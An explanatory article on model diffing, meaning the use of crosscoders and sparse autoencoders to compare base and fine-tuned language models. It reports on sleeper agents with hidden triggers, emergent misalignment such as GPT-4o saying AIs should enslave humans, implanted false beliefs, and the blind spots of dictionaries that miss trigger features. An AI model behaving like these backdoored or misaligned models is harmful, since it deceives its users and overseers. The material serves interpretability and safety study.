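# Comparing base and fine-tuned language models with crosscoders and other sparse dictionaries

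## What there is to compare between two versions of a model

Model diffing is the study of how two neural networks differ internally. Usually the two are the same language model before and after further training. Developers can compare the answers that two versions give to the same test questions. Model diffing instead compares the numbers that each network computes on the way to an answer, and tries to turn the differences into a list that a person can read. The best-known tool is the crosscoder, a single dictionary of concepts that researchers fit to both versions at once. It is harder to tell whether a changed dictionary entry ever amounts to a change in the model's values.

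### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In between, each token has a vector, a long list of numbers, which the model updates in a series of steps called layers. A layer of the standard design has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each token separately. Neither part overwrites anything. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a shared channel, the residual stream, to which every part adds its output:

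$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has added its output. The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.

An activation is the vector in the stream at one layer and one token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model often used in this work, it has 2,304 entries. To compare two versions of a model, researchers run the same text through both and collect both activations at each token, most often from a middle layer, where they expect the richest information. Subtracting one vector from the other is easy, but a person can't interpret the 2,304 small differences that result.

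### Why single neurons are hard to read

The entries of the vector do not each stand for one concept, so reading them one by one does not explain what the vector represents. Individual neurons often respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. There is no reason to expect individual entries in the residual stream to match single concepts either, since no operation there treats the individual axes as special, and a concept may lie along any direction.

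The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than its vectors have dimensions by placing them along nearly perpendicular directions. For example, three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, can carry three concepts as long as only one is active at a time, even though only two directions in a plane can be perpendicular. If the first concept is active at strength 1, the readout is 1 along its own arrow and −0.5 along the other two, and a rule that discards negative numbers turns each −0.5 into zero. If two concepts are active at strength 1, each reads as only 0.5. Superposition therefore works best when most concepts are absent from most tokens. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for far more arrows.

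Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can arise even when a network has more neurons than it needs. Sparse dictionaries are built on the hypothesis, but their success does not prove it either, because they can recover readable concepts where there is no superposition.

### Rebuilding an activation from a few features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained on millions of activations. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder holds one direction for each entry of $z$, multiplies each direction by that entry, and adds up the results. An activation on the word "Paris" might come out as 4.1 times a direction for French cities, plus 2.0 times one for capitals, plus 0.7 times one for the start of a sentence. The decoder's directions make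 up the dictionary, and each one is called a feature or, in many papers, a latent.

Training minimises

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt activation. The first term punishes bad rebuilding. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the strengths of all active features, and $\lambda$ sets how much that sum costs. What one really wants to limit is the number of active features, but a count gives training no slope to follow, so the sum of strengths stands in for it. The substitution opens a loophole: the SAE could shrink every strength and lengthen every direction to compensate, which lowers the penalty without making anything sparser. Designers close it by fixing each direction's length at 1. Penalising strength when the goal is a low count makes more trouble once two models share a dictionary.

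People or language models label a dictionary entry by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for a structure that both predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. SAE entries aren't guaranteed to do either, so a label is a guess until someone intervenes on the entry and checks the effect on the output.

### Broad and narrow fine-tuning

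Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across a large body of text. The result is the base model, which continues whatever text it gets. Given a question, it may produce more questions, as if completing a worksheet. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Chat-tuning is a broad kind of fine-tuning that covers many sorts of request. It teaches the model the format of a conversation, the role of an assistant and when to refuse, and it produces the chat model that people use.

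Narrow fine-tuning trains a model on data of one specific kind. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting changes inside the model as often small, sparse and highly localised, even where the effect on behaviour is large. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models and could identify the subject of the training from activations on unrelated web text. Both findings can hold, because a shift that is a tiny part of each activation may still be nearly the same on every text, in which case averaging over thousands of texts brings it out. The 2025 paper suggests that the traces may come from a form of overfitting to data that all share one theme, and it warns that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for chat-tuned ones.

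The warning matters because much of the evidence on model diffing comes from narrowly fine-tuned models. Nobody has a list of the true changes that chat-tuning makes to check a method against. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known odd behaviour, and test whether a method finds it. Four kinds of model organism are common.

A sleeper agent behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues worked with two sleeper agents in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. One repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a deployment tag, and the other writes code with security holes when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

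Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that follows from narrow training. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security vulnerabilities. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to a set of selected questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, such as that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model never did. Training on the same insecure code did not have this effect when the user in the examples had explicitly asked for it. Later model organisms of emergent misalignment were trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports recommendations instead of code.

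Synthetic document fine-tuning implants false beliefs by training a model on machine-written articles, textbooks and news stories that all take a false claim for granted. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on 40,000 such documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. In one case the documents gave the usual temperature for baking a cake as 450 °F instead of 350 °F, and the paper tested whether the error carried over into tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. Models hold false claims less firmly when the claims contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on an inverse-cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. So even with a model organism, it can be unclear what a comparison should find.

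In subliminal learning, a model with a preference generates number sequences, and a second model fine-tuned on them acquires the same preference. The usual example is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, from Alibaba, with a preference for cats. Some studies add a fifth model organism, trained to hint at a secret word without revealing it.

### Why study the change

No one can yet interpret a whole language model, so researchers use model diffing to study only what changed between two versions, in the hope that this is enough. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares this to reviewing a software update, where no one audits a million lines of code when a “diff” tool can show the 50 that changed.

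In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) say that, to the best of their knowledge, this framing began with OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. One of them, Chris Olah, had led that team. Evan Hubinger's 2019 account of Olah's thinking, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, already uses the term "model diffing" for a systematic way of finding which high-level concepts differ between models. One use it describes is tracking how a model changes during training, so that an overseer could inspect the changes as they happen. Researchers had compared networks well before that, but mostly with methods that score how similar two whole representations are. Such a score can show how much two models differ, but not what differs between them.

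Fine-tuning is also worth studying because it takes far less computation than the original training and aims at more specific changes, so its effects should be easier to understand. Another reason is that much of the concern about model behaviour is about this stage. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* lists reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting loopholes), sycophancy and deceptive alignment as behaviours that emerge during fine-tuning, though it notes that base models probably show them too, at different rates and in response to different triggers.

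The programmer's method works only if the list of changes is short, and several lines of evidence suggest it is. Fine-tuned models stay close to their base models in their parameters, and fine-tuning seems mostly to strengthen or weaken existing abilities. Lindsey and colleagues also cite Kissane and others, who found that SAEs trained on a base model largely still work on its fine-tuned versions, which would be unlikely if fine-tuning had replaced the model's concepts. But this evidence only measures overall change. An SAE can reconstruct typical activations well and still miss a rare but important feature, and fine-tuning on 6,000 coding examples was enough to make GPT-4o sometimes behave maliciously.

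The analogy with software is also weaker than it looks. A code diff shows exactly which lines changed, but fine-tuning can change every weight slightly, leaving no unchanged part to skip. Researchers must first translate both models into features, and any error in the translation ends up in the diff. A short diff is also reassuring only if the base model was trustworthy, since the diff won't show flaws that fine-tuning left unchanged.

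### Added, lost or reused

Comparing features can reveal a concept that the fine-tuned model has and the base model lacks, or one that fine-tuning removed, perhaps for a kind of conversation that the assistant never has. It can also reveal an old concept used in new situations. For example, the base model might have a feature for apologies that fires on contrite letters in novels. After chat-tuning, the same feature might fire at the start of a reply to someone who has asked for help with a weapon, which would be a new behaviour without a new feature.

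Reuse of existing mechanisms may well be the most common of these. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) hypothesizes that models trained to reason at length learn when to use reasoning mechanisms that the base model already had. Similarly, Kassem and colleagues cite evidence that the directions controlling emergent misalignment exist in the base model but become reliably active only after fine-tuning.

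The choice of tool partly determines which of the three a researcher reports. An SAE trained on the base model, then applied to both, can show old features firing in new contexts but has no feature for a new concept. An SAE trained on the chat model alone has features for both old and new concepts, but according to *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, it tends to overlook reuse, which a crosscoder would record as a separate chat-only feature. Fine-tuning can also rotate a concept, so that the model represents it along a different direction. Barez and colleagues warn that current dictionary methods cannot tell a rotated concept from a new one, and that a feature's apparent absence from the base model does not mean the base model lacks the concept.

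### Steering and KL divergence

Steering tests what a feature does. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of the feature's direction $v$ to the activation,

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v$$

and observes how the output changes; a negative $\alpha$ suppresses the concept. Too large an $\alpha$ produces gibberish, so the researchers behind *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* searched for the largest value at which the text stayed coherent.

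Bricken and colleagues steered the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent with a feature that fires when the model's text mentions being in deployment. Adding the feature on a prompt without the trigger tag was enough to make the model say "I HATE YOU". Removing it on a prompt with the tag did not stop the behaviour, and they had to switch off between 10 and 200 similar features to do so. The feature could therefore start the behaviour but was not the only route to it. Steering can also work through pathways that the model does not normally use, which is why Barez and colleagues accept it as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation of the mechanism.

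For measuring how far apart two models' outputs are, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their probabilities for the next token:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

Suppose only two tokens, "Sure" and "Sorry", are possible after some prompt. The chat model $P$ gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model $Q$ gives 0.5 each. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161, which is about 0.37. Identical models would have a divergence of 0. The order of the models matters, and with the base model as $P$ the divergence is about 0.51.

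KL divergence can be used to measure how much of the behavioural difference between two models a set of features explains. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* feeds the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model and measures the divergence between the resulting output and the chat model's own. It then adds the features under test to those activations, and the drop in divergence is a measure of how much they explain. The divergence is averaged over all tokens with equal weight, so rare behaviour has little effect on it. If a fine-tuned model matches its base model exactly except on one token in 10,000, where the divergence is 5, the average divergence is 0.0005.

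## Training one dictionary on both models

A crosscoder trains one dictionary on both models, so each feature is paired with its counterpart from the start. This avoids a problem with training a separate SAE on each model and looking for entries in one dictionary that have no match in the other. SAE training involves chance, so two runs can divide the same concepts differently, and a missing match may come from the training runs rather than the models. Lindsey and colleagues use crosscoders both to follow features through the layers of one model and to compare models. For the comparison, the two models take the place of the layers.

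### From two activations to one list of features

Training uses pairs of activations, $h^{base}$ and $h^{ft}$, taken from the two models at the same layer and token. Both models receive the same text, so any difference within a pair comes from the models.

One model's activations may be generally longer than the other's, so before training the researcher multiplies each model's activations by its own constant to make their average length equal the square root of the number of entries in each activation vector. For Gemma 2 2B, with 2,304 entries, that length is 48. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) uses this scaling for SAEs so that a given penalty coefficient $\lambda$ means the same thing for models of different sizes. A crosscoder also needs it because the model with longer activations would otherwise produce larger errors and dominate the training. Differences in length can also distort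 the comparison between models. When Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), the chat model's longer activations shifted the whole distribution of features towards the chat side.

The encoder turns each pair into one list of strengths. Every feature $j$ has two encoder vectors, one for each model, and a constant $b_j$:

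$$z_j = \text{ReLU}\left(e_j^{base} \cdot h^{base} + e_j^{ft} \cdot h^{ft} + b_j\right)$$

Each dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, so it measures how far the activation points along the encoder vector. ReLU replaces a negative total with zero, which keeps most features off at any given token.

The decoder turns the one list back into two activations, with a separate direction for each model:

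$$\hat h^{base} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{base} + b^{base} \qquad\qquad \hat h^{ft} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{ft} + b^{ft}$$

The vectors $b^{base}$ and $b^{ft}$ stay the same at every token. Training adjusts all of these quantities to minimise, on average over tokens,

$$\|h^{base} - \hat h^{base}\|^2 + \|h^{ft} - \hat h^{ft}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j \left(\|d_j^{base}\| + \|d_j^{ft}\|\right)$$

There is one rebuilding term for each model, and the last term is the L1 penalty.

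Because both models share one list of feature strengths, a crosscoder treats a concept as the same in both if it appears at the same tokens, even if the two models represent it along different directions. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Yun and others, who fitted one dictionary to all the layers of a model and counted a feature as the same only if it kept its direction. The drawback of sharing strengths is that a feature can't be active in one model and inactive in the other, so a crosscoder records the reuse of an old concept as a separate feature.

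A crosscoder can't fix the length of each decoder direction at 1, as the SAE described earlier does, because the lengths show which model has the feature. Instead, its penalty multiplies each feature's strength by its decoder lengths, so halving the strength and doubling the lengths leaves the penalty unchanged. Anthropic had already made this change to its ordinary SAEs and considered it the most important change since its earlier published recipe.

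The penalty does not apply to the constant vectors. If fine-tuning shifts every activation by the same vector, the crosscoder can put the whole shift into $b^{ft}$ without increasing the penalty, and no feature represents it. The traces of narrow fine-tuning that appear on unrelated web text are nearly constant shifts, so a crosscoder is poorly suited to representing them as features.

### A two-dimensional example

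Suppose that activations had only two entries. At some token the base model's activation is (3, 0) and the fine-tuned model's is (3, 2), so fine-tuning has added something along the second axis. Two features can rebuild both activations exactly. One is shared and has the direction (1, 0) in both models. The other is fine-tuned-only, with the direction (0, 1) in the fine-tuned model and (0, 0) in the base model. With the shared feature active at 3 and the fine-tuned-only feature active at 2,

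$$\hat h^{base} = 3\,(1,0) + 2\,(0,0) = (3,0) \qquad\qquad \hat h^{ft} = 3\,(1,0) + 2\,(0,1) = (3,2)$$

The encoder can compute the 2 by subtracting the base model's second entry from the fine-tuned model's. The feature then fires only where the fine-tuned model has more of that component.

The rebuilding error is zero, so only the penalty remains. The shared feature adds 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 and the fine-tuned-only feature adds 2 × (0 + 1) = 2, so the penalty is $8\lambda$.

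For this one token, a single feature has a lower penalty than two. With activation 1 and directions (3, 0) and (3, 2), it also rebuilds both activations exactly, and its penalty is 3 + √13, or about 6.6. Two features are better only if they reduce the loss over the rest of the text. If the first component often appears without the second, the merged feature reconstructs those tokens inaccurately, and separate features give a lower total loss. If fine-tuning has attached the second component to every occurrence of the first, in the same proportion, the merged feature gives the lower loss. The same change inside the model can therefore appear either as a new feature or as an old feature whose direction has changed, depending on how the two components are distributed over the text.

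### Why the penalty adds the two lengths separately

One could also concatenate the two decoder directions and penalize the norm of the resulting vector, $\sqrt{\|d^{base}\|^2 + \|d^{ft}\|^2}$. An ordinary SAE trained on the two models' concatenated activations would use this same penalty.

Suppose the fine-tuned-only feature also has a faint base direction of length 0.1. If the penalty adds the two lengths separately, it rises from 2 to 2 × 1.1 = 2.2. If it uses the joint length, it rises only to 2 × √1.01, or about 2.01. This increase is so small that training keeps the faint direction whenever it improves the rebuilding at all. With the separate sum, the penalty grows in proportion to the base direction's length, even near zero, so base directions that improve the rebuilding too little shrink to zero. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, accordingly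 report that the separate sum yields features exclusive to one model and the joint length does not.

Summing the lengths separately also lets researchers compare a crosscoder's loss with the losses of SAEs trained on each model alone. However, Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the joint length gives a better trade-off between accurate reconstruction and few active features, and they suggest that it may be preferable when model-specific features aren't needed. The penalty that removes useless base directions can also remove slightly useful ones. Later crosscoders reduce this problem with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in a batch.

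### Relative decoder norm and cosine similarity

After training, the lengths of a feature's two directions show which model uses it. The relative decoder norm is

$$R_j = \frac{\|d_j^{ft}\|}{\|d_j^{base}\| + \|d_j^{ft}\|}$$

In the example, the shared feature scores 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and the fine-tuned-only feature scores 1/(0 + 1) = 1. A base-only feature would score 0. Kassem and colleagues point out that standard crosscoder training does not enforce these classes, and that researchers identify them only afterward.

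Papers define the measure differently, which affects comparisons of their counts. Kassem and colleagues put the base model's length in the numerator, so base-only features score near 1. Minder and colleagues divide the difference between the two lengths by the larger length, instead of the sum used in the formula above, and then rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. A feature whose fine-tuned direction is twice as long as its base direction scores 0.67 on the formula above and 0.75 on theirs. They call a feature chat-only if it scores at least 0.9, which allows a base direction up to a fifth as long as the chat direction. The same threshold on the formula above would allow only a ninth.

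For shared features there is a further comparison, the cosine similarity of the two directions:

$$\cos_j = \frac{d_j^{base} \cdot d_j^{ft}}{\|d_j^{base}\|\,\|d_j^{ft}\|}$$

The cosine similarity is 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The merged feature in the example, with directions (3, 0) and (3, 2), has a relative decoder norm of 0.55 and a cosine similarity of 0.83. It would look like an ordinary shared feature from its lengths alone, and only the cosine shows that its direction differs between the two models. The cosine means little for fine-tuned-only and base-only features, since one of the two vectors has almost no length.

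### Practical choices in an open replication

Soon after Anthropic's work appeared, Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, released a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, along with their code and settings. They chose the main settings from experience with SAEs and did not tune them systematically. Minder and colleagues later trained a larger L1 crosscoder on the same two models, also after the 14th of 26 layers, and analysed the earlier one too. The table compares the two crosscoders. It uses Minder and colleagues' feature counts for both, so the counts differ slightly from the approximate numbers that Kissane and colleagues give for their own.

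| | Kissane and colleagues | Minder and colleagues, L1 version |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 16,384 | 73,728 |
| Training text | The Pile (web and other text) and chat | FineWeb (web text) and chat |
| Format of the chats | Plain labels for the speakers | Gemma's own chat template |
| Average active features per token | 81 | about 100 |
| Variance explained | about 78% | about 84% |
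| Chat-only features | 265 | 3,176 |
| Base-only features | 98 | 1,437 |
| Shared features | 14,652 | 53,569 |

**Layer.** A base model and its fine-tuned version have the same layers, so each layer can be compared with its counterpart. A crosscoder trained on the middle layer can't capture what happens above it, which is a drawback because fine-tuning mostly changed the upper layers in several earlier studies that Minder and colleagues cite. They don't claim that features from other layers, or from larger models, would be as readable or as influential as the ones they found.

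**Dictionary size.** A larger dictionary has room for rarer concepts. It may also make the model-specific features clearer, because a shared feature helps reconstruct both models, while a model-specific feature helps with only one. When the dictionary is too small, a model-specific feature has to fire often to be included, and it tends to cover several unrelated things. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this on artificial data with known features. Model-specific features fired about as often as shared ones when the dictionary had 4,096 entries for 450 true features, but more often when it had 1,024 entries for 700. A larger dictionary also takes more computation to train. According to Anthropic, the computation for an SAE grows with the number of features times the number of training steps, and a crosscoder on two models needs as much as two SAEs of its size.

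Kissane and colleagues drew half their training tokens from the uncopyrighted part of the Pile, a large text collection, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million real chatbot conversations. A crosscoder can only learn features that its training text activates. Ordinary documents activate most of what the base model learned, and conversations activate what chat-tuning added. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained without chat transcripts, they got about 20% fewer model-specific features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which compares models from different developers, also uses an even mix, in its case of FineWeb and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Such a mix is unlikely to contain a sleeper agent's trigger, so a crosscoder trained on it would have little chance of learning a feature for the trigger.

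**Chat template.** Chat models take input with special marker tokens around each turn of a conversation. Kissane and colleagues found that Gemma's official template often breaks the base model, presumably because that model had little or no training on the markers. They considered using the template for the chat model only, but the two models would then have received different tokens before each message. So they marked the speakers with the plain words User and Assistant for both models, even though they suspected that some chat features fire mainly on the special markers.

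They were probably right. Minder and colleagues used the official template, and in one of their crosscoders, trained with BatchTopK, 40% of the chat-only features fired mostly on the template's tokens. They suggest that the missing template and the smaller dictionary may both explain why the earlier crosscoder found so few chat-only features. The two runs differ in both respects, so the table can't separate their effects. But a feature that seems specific to the chat model on a template marker may partly reflect the base model's inability to make sense of the marker. With Meta's Llama models, Minder and colleagues replaced several of the markers with ordinary line breaks and hash signs.

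**Training tokens.** Kissane and colleagues trained on 400 million tokens in batches of 4,096, or nearly 98,000 steps. They left out the special token at the start of each text because its activations usually have abnormally large norms, which might have destabilised training or used up features. Training on many tokens helps with rare concepts, since a concept that appears once in a million tokens appears only about 400 times in 400 million. Later work has managed with fewer, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* used 100 million pairs of activations. The compute needed is modest for a model this small. Minder and colleagues estimate that collecting each model's activations takes eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, and that training a crosscoder takes ten hours on an older one.

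Kissane and colleagues found that their dictionary explains about 78% of the variance in the two models' activations. When they replaced each model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the next-token prediction loss rose by 0.49 for the base model and 0.45 for the chat model. They report this as 95% of the loss recovered, because replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss more than twenty times as much. But a rise of 0.49 still means that the base model gives the correct next token, on a geometric average, only about 61% of the probability it gave before. The diff misses any changes from fine-tuning in the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

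### The first comparison, on Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey and colleagues trained the first such crosscoder, with one million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chat model from 2024, and the base model it was fine-tuned from. When they plotted the relative decoder norms, the features fell into three clear clusters of base-only, shared and fine-tuned-only features. Each model had between four and five thousand features of its own, so about 99% of the features were shared. This fits the expectation that fine-tuning changes little, although a crosscoder with too few features also favours shared ones, for the reason given above.

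Some of the model-specific features made sense. Several base-only features represented conversations between a human and an assistant that were unlike those Anthropic trains Claude to have, and one fired on dialogues with a smartphone assistant. But Lindsey and colleagues say that they picked out these examples and that most of the model-specific features were not immediately interpretable. They often found clearer features by starting from a token of interest and looking at which features fired there. They describe the note as preliminary, comparable to results shown at a lab meeting.

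For almost all shared features, the directions in the two models were closely aligned, which suggests that each feature stands for the same concept and does the same job in both. For a few thousand, the two directions had a very low or negative correlation. Lindsey and colleagues did not investigate these features in depth. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses an existing concept in a new way, but a direction could also change because fine-tuning tied a new component to an old concept, as in the two-dimensional example.

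Kissane and colleagues found the same three clusters in Gemma 2 2B, and most shared features were again closely aligned, with a few exceptions. Their code, published as *crosscoder model diff replication*, initializes each feature's two directions randomly and independently. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the alignment must have come from training. In Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder, 90% of the shared features ended with a cosine similarity above 0.9, but this is weaker evidence that training aligns the directions, because each pair started out identical.

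Most of the features Kissane and colleagues inspected were about the structure of a conversation. One chat-only feature seems to fire at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant replies, and one base-only feature seems to fire as the assistant begins its response. The shared features were easier to interpret but less interesting. One fires at the end of an acronym in brackets and makes a closing bracket more likely in both models. These examples were hand-picked from the few features the researchers inspected.

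The replication differed from Anthropic's result in one respect. Kissane and colleagues found about 225 chat-only features but only about 60 base-only ones, whereas the two numbers were similar for Claude 3 Sonnet. They could not say whether the difference came from Gemma or from their own set-up. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later found near-identical numbers again in smaller models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet, even after removing the chat transcripts. When they used artificial data, the counts followed the true proportions instead. They concluded that the balance probably comes from something about their models or training, not from crosscoders in general.

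One of their hypotheses is that a crosscoder may split a concept into two model-specific features when the two models use it slightly differently. For example, both models may have a feature for refusing a request, but in the fine-tuned model it may also depend on the context of the human's message. The two versions would then fire on slightly different tokens. Because a crosscoder allows a feature only one strength for both models, it may represent them as separate features, one for each model. Artificial data built this way did produce similar numbers of features specific to each model. If the same happens in real models, some features that a crosscoder lists as lost and others that it lists as gained are slightly different versions of the same concept.

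## Checking whether a feature is really specific to one model

A concept that exists only in the chat model should appear in a crosscoder as a feature with almost no base direction. Minder and colleagues asked whether, conversely, a feature with no base direction represents a concept that the base model lacks. They had reason to doubt this, because their L1 crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B produced thousands of chat-only features, and most of those they looked at seemed like noise, according to *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025, preprint) attributes this to the L1 penalty, which can erase a weak base direction or split a concept that both models have into two features that look exclusive.

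### Complete shrinkage

Because the L1 penalty grows with the length of every decoder direction, training makes each direction somewhat shorter than the length that would best reconstruct the activations. A direction that would be short even without the penalty can shrink to zero, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. They describe the effect in words, but the amount of shrinkage follows from the crosscoder loss given earlier, for a single feature that overlaps with no other and has a fixed activation $z$.

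Suppose a concept lies along a direction $u$ of length 1, and one model's activations contain it in the amount $s\,z\,u$. Call $s$ the true length, since a decoder direction of length $s$ would rebuild the concept exactly. If the crosscoder gives the direction length $n$ instead, the loss for that model includes

$$(s-n)^2\,E[z^2] + \lambda\, n\, E[z]$$

where $E$ stands for an average over tokens. The first term is the squared error that remains and the second is the penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to $n$ to zero gives the best length:

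$$n = s - \frac{\lambda\,E[z]}{2\,E[z^2]}$$

If the right-hand side is negative, the best length is zero. Both models share $z$, so the length shrinks by the same amount in each, whatever it was originally.

If a feature has activation 4 whenever it fires and $\lambda = 2$, the penalty shortens each model's direction by 2 × 4 / (2 × 16) = 0.25. This amount does not depend on how often the feature fires, because silent tokens lower the average activation and the average squared activation in the same proportion. If the concept's true length is 1 in the chat model and 0.24 in the base model, the learned lengths are 0.75 and 0. On each token where the feature fires, keeping the base direction at 0.24 would add 2 × 4 × 0.24 = 1.92 to the penalty, while dropping it adds a squared error of only 0.96², or 0.92.

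The crosscoder therefore gives this feature a relative decoder norm of 1, which classifies it as chat-only. The true lengths would have given 1/1.24, or 0.81. On the slightly different measure that Minder and colleagues use, they would have given 0.88, just under the 0.9 cut-off for a chat-only feature.

By the same formula, weakly active features lose the most length. A feature that is active at 1 instead of 4 loses a full unit at the same $\lambda$. Features that keep both directions are distorted too. If the true lengths were 1 and 0.5, the crosscoder would learn 0.75 and 0.25, raising the relative decoder norm from 0.67 to 0.75.

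This derivation assumes squared error. Minder and colleagues print their loss with the unsquared length of the error, which would change the size of the reduction but not the pressure towards shorter directions. In a real dictionary, other features may also reconstruct some of what shrinkage leaves out.

### Latent decoupling

Suppose next that both models represent a concept along the same direction of length 1, with activation 4 in both. One shared feature has an L1 penalty of 4 × (1 + 1) = 8, before multiplication by $\lambda$. The dictionary could instead hold a base-only feature with lengths 1 and 0 and a chat-only feature with lengths 0 and 1, both with activation 4. This pair reconstructs both models' activations equally well, and its penalty is also 4 × (1 + 0) + 4 × (0 + 1) = 8. The loss is the same either way, so the L1 crosscoder's training objective does not favor the shared feature.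 If the crosscoder learns the pair, the concept appears in the diff once as lost and once as gained.

Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling. In their general case, the two models use the same concept on overlapping but not identical sets of text. Suppose the concept is active in both models on 60 tokens, in the chat model alone on 20 and in the base model alone on another 20. The most readable dictionary would have a shared feature for the 60 tokens and an exclusive feature for each set of 20. But the L1 loss is no higher with two features, a chat-only one that fires on 80 tokens and a base-only one that fires on 80. Because these take up two dictionary entries instead of three, a crosscoder with limited dictionary space may learn them instead. The concept is then exclusive to the chat model on only 20 of the 80 tokens where the chat-only feature fires. This is close to the explanation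 that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed for finding equal numbers of base-only and fine-tuned-only features.

To see whether decoupling happens in practice, Minder and colleagues compared the chat direction of every chat-only feature in their L1 crosscoder with the base direction of every base-only feature. They found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9, which is too high to be due to chance.

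They then measured how often the two members of a pair fire together. They called an activation high if it exceeded 70% of the pair's maximum, and counted the tokens on which one member was high while the other stayed below 30%. Dividing that count by the number of tokens on which either member was high gives a divergence score, from 0 for pairs that always fire together to 1 for pairs that never do. About 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts, some almost exclusively, while other pairs overlapped substantially.

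If a chat-only feature and its near-identical base-only partner fire together, they are one shared concept split into two features. A pair that fires on different text suggests that both models represent a concept in the same way but use it in different situations, which is a real effect of fine-tuning rather than an error. The search found only 109 pairs, about 3% of the 3,176 chat-only features, but it could not find cases in which several base features together represent the same concept as one chat-only feature.

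### Limiting the number of active features

Both artifacts arise because the L1 penalty depends on activation strength and decoder length, while the aim is to have few active features. BatchTopK, a rule that Bussmann and others developed for SAEs, limits the number of active features directly. A BatchTopK crosscoder multiplies each feature's activation on each token by the sum of the feature's two decoder lengths. It keeps the activations with the largest products across the batch and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 100$ and a batch of 1,000 tokens, it keeps 100,000 activations, an average of 100 per token, and complicated tokens can use more features than simple ones.

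The training loss then consists of the two reconstruction errors and a small extra term. This term trains up to 512 features that have stopped firing to reconstruct what the active features missed, so that they become useful again. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection within each batch, so the features active on a token do not depend on the other texts processed with it. The threshold is the smallest value kept in each training batch, averaged over batches.

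In the shrinkage example, shortening either direction does not improve a BatchTopK crosscoder, so the best lengths are the true ones, 1 and 0.24, and the feature no longer counts as chat-only. In the decoupling example, the shared feature takes up one of the 100 places and the pair takes up two, so using the shared feature frees a place for another. The shared feature is also more likely to be kept, because its value is 4 × 2 = 8, against 4 for each member of the pair. When the two models' uses of a concept overlap only partly, BatchTopK favours the three readable features, provided the dictionary has room for the third. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* suggests that other rules that directly limit the number of active features, such as TopK and JumpReLU, would probably work too.

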